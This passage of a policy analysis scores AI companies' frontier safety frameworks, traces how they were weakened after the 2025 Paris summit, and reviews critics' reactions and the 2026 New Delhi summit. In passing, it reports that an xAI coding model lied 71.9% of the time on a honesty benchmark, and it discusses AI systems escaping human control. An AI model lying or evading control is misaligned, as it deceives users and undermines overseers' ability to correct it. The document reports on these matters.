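| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
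| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only half of the twelve frameworks included thresholds and both promises to stop, the core of what the companies had agreed to in Seoul. The median score was 18%. Nine companies scored zero on looking for risks not yet identified, and the median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%.

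These scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and acknowledge that other industries had decades to develop their methods. They also judged documents, so a careful company that writes little down would score badly. But they calculated that a company adopting the industry's best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could have promised far more without inventing anything new. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason to treat G42's third place with some caution.

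A panel of seven experts, including Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute on evidence available up to 3 June 2026. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D and Mistral an F. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but its panel and SaferAI both ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest and criticised the lack of measurable thresholds and independent oversight.

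### What happened to the frameworks after Paris

Companies have since covered more risks but weakened their promises to address them. Google DeepMind added manipulation and misalignment in version 3.0. But it replaced a numerical example of when AI would be speeding up AI research too much, a doubling of the pace, with the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also began to allow comparisons with competitors' models to justify releasing its own. xAI's August 2025 text dropped the draft's commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at either company, although the Seoul text had required public reasons.

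xAI's new limits met their first test within a week. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on MASK. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher, writing for the watchdog group the Midas Project, replied that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with models that act on their own, as coding models do.

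A similar dispute followed in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cyber risk. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability OpenAI had no robust way to measure. Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. No independent body could settle the matter before the release.

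Anthropic made the most important change that month. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, it explained itself at length. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said that policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

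Karnofsky described a real weakness, because a company that must stop when a test finds danger has a strong reason not to find any. Kaplan's argument is harder to accept. Anthropic's main American competitors had made the same promise in Seoul, so on paper Anthropic was not acting alone. But no company could rely on the others to keep their word, and no government had committed to making them do so. This explains the retreat better than bad faith does, and Gallagher also blames the system more than the people in it.

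The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Four of the six companies that had promised to halt both development and deployment have therefore retreated. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) keeps the promise to pause and adds loss of control and harmful manipulation to the list of dangerous capabilities. It does not yet set thresholds for either and says only that the company is studying them. Microsoft also dropped its rule of repeating detailed tests every six months, and will now repeat them when a model's risks change materially.

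The number of companies with published frameworks has changed much less. Four more companies joined the commitments after Seoul, bringing the total to 20, and METR counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight companies failed to publish, including all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. METR lists six, because it puts IBM and Samsung in a separate category. Zhipu and Mistral still had no public framework in June 2026. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, had meanwhile signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely.

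### Which laws now require a framework

When the companies signed their promises in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio said these would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Since then, California has passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and New York has passed the RAISE Act, which has similar requirements. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. In its 2026 framework revision, Microsoft stopped using 10<sup>26</sup> operations as its trigger for screening a model and now screens any model that falls under these laws or the EU's AI Act.

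The American laws let the companies decide most of what their safety frameworks contain. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, so its more detailed policy has no legal force. The policy analyst Dean Ball sees an advantage in this flexibility because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. That is a good reason to keep technical limits out of a statute, but it does not explain why companies should also judge their own compliance. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits.

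The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is stricter about what a framework must contain. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk and may proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable, according to passages METR quotes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed, xAI has accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so Mistral may have written one that regulators can read, even though it has never published the one it promised for Paris.

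## Why did Amodei, Bengio and Tegmark call the summit a missed opportunity, and who disagreed?

Safety specialists were calling the Paris summit a failure before it opened. In the first week of February 2025, *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, published a 30 January draft of the summit statement, along with the first reactions to it. After the summit, several of the best-known people in AI called it a "missed opportunity". Some people who wanted less talk of AI safety also called it that, but they meant that the summit had missed a different opportunity.

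### Reactions to the leaked draft

Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK's AI safety institute, told Transformer that the draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes" and nothing concrete about technical research or government testing. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". An anonymous specialist in AI governance wanted governments to declare that they would prepare for companies being able to build AGI within a few years. Stuart Russell, quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

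Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, was milder. He thought the observatory on AI's energy use was an important step and the public interest platform was promising, but he too wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

The criticism did not change the safety paragraph, which has the same wording in the January draft and the final text. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended the summit, cites a report in The Times that Washington had ruled out any reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Existential risk was already missing from the draft on 30 January, ten days after President Trump took office, while both the draft and the final text mention the UN and sustainability. If the report is right, the Americans failed on two of their three demands, and the French may not have had to change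 the text to meet the third.

Bradley made one good prediction. He thought signing such a text would not be in the new US administration's interests, and that if the US declined, the UK should strongly consider declining too.

### What Amodei, Bengio and Tegmark wanted

In a statement on the website of Anthropic, the company he heads, Dario Amodei thanked the French government and then asked for "greater focus and urgency". His reason was a forecast. Possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, AI systems would be comparable to a new state full of highly intelligent people, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wanted three subjects at the top of the next summit's agenda:

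- Democracies should stay ahead in AI, so that authoritarian states cannot use it to dominate others militarily. This meant paying more attention to the supply of chips and chip-making equipment, and to cybersecurity.
- Governments should address the security risks, both from people misusing AI to make weapons and from AI systems acting on their own. Amodei wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety frameworks and to help measure the dangers, including through outside testers.
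- Governments should prepare for what could be the largest change to the labour market in history. They should begin by monitoring how people use AI at work, as Anthropic had just begun to do with its Economic Index, and eventually make sure that everyone shares in the gains.

Amodei had a commercial interest in some of this, since tighter control of chips would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His complaint was also weaker on jobs than on security. The Paris signatories had planned a network of observatories on AI and work, which is close to the monitoring he asked for, but nothing comparable for weapons or loss of control.

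Yoshua Bengio's criticism was narrower. He credited the summit with important discussions about innovation in health and the environment, but said those promises would come true only if governments dealt realistically with the risks of frontier models. According to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, he wrote that the scientific evidence put major dangers close enough for world leaders to "take them much more seriously", and that the summit had missed this opportunity. The experts on his own report disagreed about when, or whether, people might lose control of AI. Bengio's argument didn't require them to agree on a date, because a serious chance of severe harm within several years would be reason enough for governments to prepare. The summit statement contains no such preparations.

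Max Tegmark's view changed the most. Before the summit, he told AFP that France had been "a wonderful champion of international collaboration" and that there was "a big fork in the road" in Paris, according to The News. His organisation, FLI, had spent months on proposals. Imane Bello (2024), who led its work on the summit, had recommended that the Seoul commitments become part of the European rules then being drafted, so that companies would not face two sets of standards.

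Afterwards, Tegmark said the process begun at Bletchley had been "guillotined". According to Knott, he said the statement "completely ignores the scientific and political consensus" that countries had reached at Bletchley on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. The statement does omit those risks, but Tegmark overstated the earlier agreement. The Bletchley text concerns highly capable models and problems of control, and does not mention AI that is smarter than people.

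According to Davies in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, Tegmark also argued that the weakness of the statement "led countries not to sign". This may be partly true of the UK, which complained about a lack of clarity and about national security, but it is a poor explanation for the US, whose vice president had told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety."

### Where the critics disagreed with each other

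Amodei and Tegmark used similar language about urgency but wanted nearly opposite policies towards China. Amodei wanted democracies to gain and keep a lead. Tegmark had argued at IASEAI '25 that China and the US should both stop AGI because neither could control it.

The disagreement between Amodei and Tegmark depends on how hard AI is to control. If a careful developer can make AGI safe, it matters a lot who builds it first, and a lead gives that developer time to do so. If nobody can make it safe, a lead only brings the disaster sooner. Both plans also have practical weaknesses. Amodei's requires the leading country to slow down when it sees danger, even with rivals close behind, and Tegmark's requires two hostile governments to check on each other's laboratories. Chip controls could support either plan, by preserving a country's lead or by helping to enforce an agreement.

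The critics also disagreed about whether the American and British refusals to sign were good news. Wildeford was glad of them because he thought the statement focused on the wrong issues and had split the international community. He listed Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines among the other Bletchley signatories that didn't sign. The AI researcher Daniel Eth said he was proud of both countries. Connor Axiotes, another safety advocate, was less sure how happy to be, because neither government seemed to have refused in order to take a stand for AI safety. His doubt seems justified, at least about the US.

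The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took positions that are hard to reconcile. CSIS reports that FLI called on countries not to sign the text because it was vague and unambitious. Yet FLI's newsletter *Meet PERCEY* described the two refusals as "another miss at the opportunity presented for meaningful cooperation". FLI may have hoped that countries would refuse and then negotiate something better, but none did.

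Ó hÉigeartaigh saw the summit process as the main problem. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, he admitted that he and many others had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing. He advised against trying to steer the next summit, in India, back to Bletchley's goals. He argued that combining extreme risks with economic growth, inclusion and present harms would produce confusion and watered-down texts, and would set the groups concerned with each subject against one another. He preferred separate talks on the security of the most advanced models. The US might accept these more easily because they would not require broad regulation. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, also writing for RUSI, still hoped for a summit with two tracks, but suggested a new forum if that failed. Their model was the 1955 Geneva conference, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War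 shared knowledge about civilian nuclear power.

Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to AI summits so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies.

In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered "missed opportunity" far too polite. He called the statement "actively harmful" and described the summit as an exercise in coordinating against safety. He argued that governments were tearing down the basis for future cooperation, citing Vance's speech and the EU's withdrawal of a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. He also interpreted bland praise from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as a warning, although Hassabis had called the discussions "really useful" and the interpretation depends entirely on what he left out.

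Mowshowitz was right that the summit did more than waste time, because Vance used it to campaign against regulation in front of dozens of governments. He was wrong that the statement ignored all previous commitments, since the signatories "note" them. International work on safety also continued. In 2025, Tegmark, Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped write the *Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities for measuring the effects of AI systems, designing them to behave as specified, and controlling them. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Tegmark said the case for safe development had recovered since Paris. But he was describing a recovery among researchers, which did not revive the governments' work on risk thresholds.

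### Who welcomed the change of subject

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, saw Paris as a chance to marginalise the idea of existential risk for good. Writing for Tech Policy Press, he argued that policymakers had adopted the vague term "AI safety" because they were embarrassed to endorse fears of human extinction but afraid to dismiss them. He thought the term drew attention away from the real dangers, which he took to be amateurs making chemical or biological weapons, disinformation, cyberattacks and algorithmic bias. He wanted governments to keep testing models for these dangers, and he approved when the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the summit. For him, the missed opportunity was that the US and the UK did not make the change final by signing the summit declaration.

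Most of the dangers on MacCarthy's list are forms of misuse that also worried Amodei, so the two differ mainly over whether AI could escape human control. But the statement does not support MacCarthy's account of what happened in Paris, because it covers only one of the dangers on his list, disinformation.

In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green took a position between the two camps. They welcomed the move away from existential threats towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work, but blamed the leading democracies for failing to agree on a common approach to regulation. They also took Vance's arguments seriously, and found that several supported more government action than he wanted. If he feared that large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors, he should support strong antitrust enforcement. If he wanted AI to help workers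 without replacing them, he would need labour protections and incentives to develop such AI.

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li asked for AI policy based on science rather than science fiction. Few safety researchers would disagree with that principle, but it is hard to say which category loss of control belongs in. Bengio's expert group treated it as hypothetical but worth studying, so a government that follows the science would have to prepare for a risk that scientists consider uncertain.

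Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, defended the summit on other grounds. She told Axios that "the right conversations are happening because the right people are here", even if the official results brought no tangible progress. The side events provide some evidence for this, as Chinese and Western researchers discussed hazards there. Political leaders seem to have had different conversations. OpenAI executives said that government leaders in private meetings were more interested in getting large data centres built in their countries than in safety. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the summit that the biggest risk could be "missing out".

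### Objections about corporate power and present harms

Many civil society groups were disappointed for reasons that had little to do with AGI. *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* said that the summit was meant to interrupt the hype about AI, but that the "false urgency of the global AI arms race" threatened to drown out the public interest. Kak and Myers West, who attended as delegates, direct AI Now, an American research institute that studies the power of technology companies. They supported the French plan for public interest AI, but thought it would fail unless governments also dealt with the few firms that control computing infrastructure and access to customers. They also wanted workers to have a decisive say in whether employers use AI at all, and objected to the prominence of military AI on the programme.

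AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, had similar complaints. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp wrote that Europe was copying the American belief that bigger AI is better, and that the summit's new Coalition for Sustainable AI avoided enforceable climate obligations. But they welcomed Current AI, a new foundation for public interest projects.

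Others thought the statement was too empty to help people whom AI was already harming. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, noted that the statement included no tools to hold companies "accountable for harms", according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration not strong enough, says Ada Lovelace* (2025). Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, the think tank that co-organised Bengio's talk on 11 February, told Davies that the signatories "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights.

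These groups and the safety advocates both wanted binding rules for large AI companies, and neither got them. But AI Now and Amodei could hardly have supported the same summit. AI Now's Kak and Myers West saw the race between countries as a story that benefits the companies, while Amodei wanted democracies to move faster in it. Tegmark was closer to AI Now on this point, since he also wanted to end it.

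### What India did with Amodei's three subjects

The next summit, the AI Impact Summit, took place in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. Its main result was another non-binding declaration, which the United States and China endorsed. Counts of the signatories again differ, from 86 countries in Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) to 91 in IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*.

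Democratic leadership in AI advanced mainly outside the New Delhi summit's official programme. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance to secure the supply of chips against Chinese competition. Japan, South Korea and the UK were already members. Amodei had wanted a similar supply-chain policy. But by then, many of America's allies no longer trusted the US to lead a democratic camp, especially after President Trump's attempt to acquire Greenland. Bengio warned in New Delhi against a world with "two hegemons who each control part of the world". Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, said that every government and hospital needed access to the "turn-on and turn-off button" of its AI.

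On jobs, leading developers made a concrete promise to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, so that policymakers could study the effects on work and productivity. This resembles Anthropic's Economic Index, although Amodei had asked governments to use their much greater resources for the same purpose.

The companies' only other joint commitment was to test their models better in underrepresented languages and cultures, which could make the models more reliable for many people but does not address weapons or loss of control. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, told Nolan that participants discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome left these risks out.

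Russell was less critical of the result than he had been of Paris, and said it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all. But he had not changed his mind about the danger, and said at the same summit that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Fortune (2026) reported.

After Paris, Wildeford guessed that India would repeat France's mistakes by default, and most accounts suggest he was right. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift in the organising idea from AI safety to adoption and development. The policy writer Amber Sinha wrote in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (2026) that the change that began in Paris had reached its "logical conclusion". A writer for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, was more hopeful, and said the emphasis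 on cooperation and shared tools "almost seemed like a shift back" to Bletchley.

Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) also complained of a missed opportunity, but meant the failure to form new coalitions of middle powers in New Delhi. It compared that summit unfavourably with Paris, which had at least produced a coalition on sustainability.

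### How Amodei's forecast has held up

Amodei kept to his forecast. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), he wrote in a January 2026 essay that a "country of geniuses" might be the most serious threat to national security in a century. The next month in New Delhi, he said the world was "increasingly close" to having one, according to AI Spectrum India's *Dario Amodei at AI India Impact Summit 2026*.

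As of December 2026, Amodei's forecast looks good for mathematics and software. AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is less clear that they amount to a "country of geniuses". Proofs and code are unusually easy to check, which makes it easier to train systems and to trust their results, but much other expert work is harder to check. Amodei's earliest dates run to the end of 2027, so the rest of his forecast could still come true on time.

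This progress supports his claim that governments had little time, and it makes the talk of science fiction in Paris look complacent. But it does not settle his dispute with MacCarthy. To escape human control, a system would have to be very capable and also act against the people directing it, and solving a hard mathematics problem is not evidence that it would act against them. The progress also does not resolve AI Now's worry about a few powerful companies, which grows more serious as those companies' systems improve.
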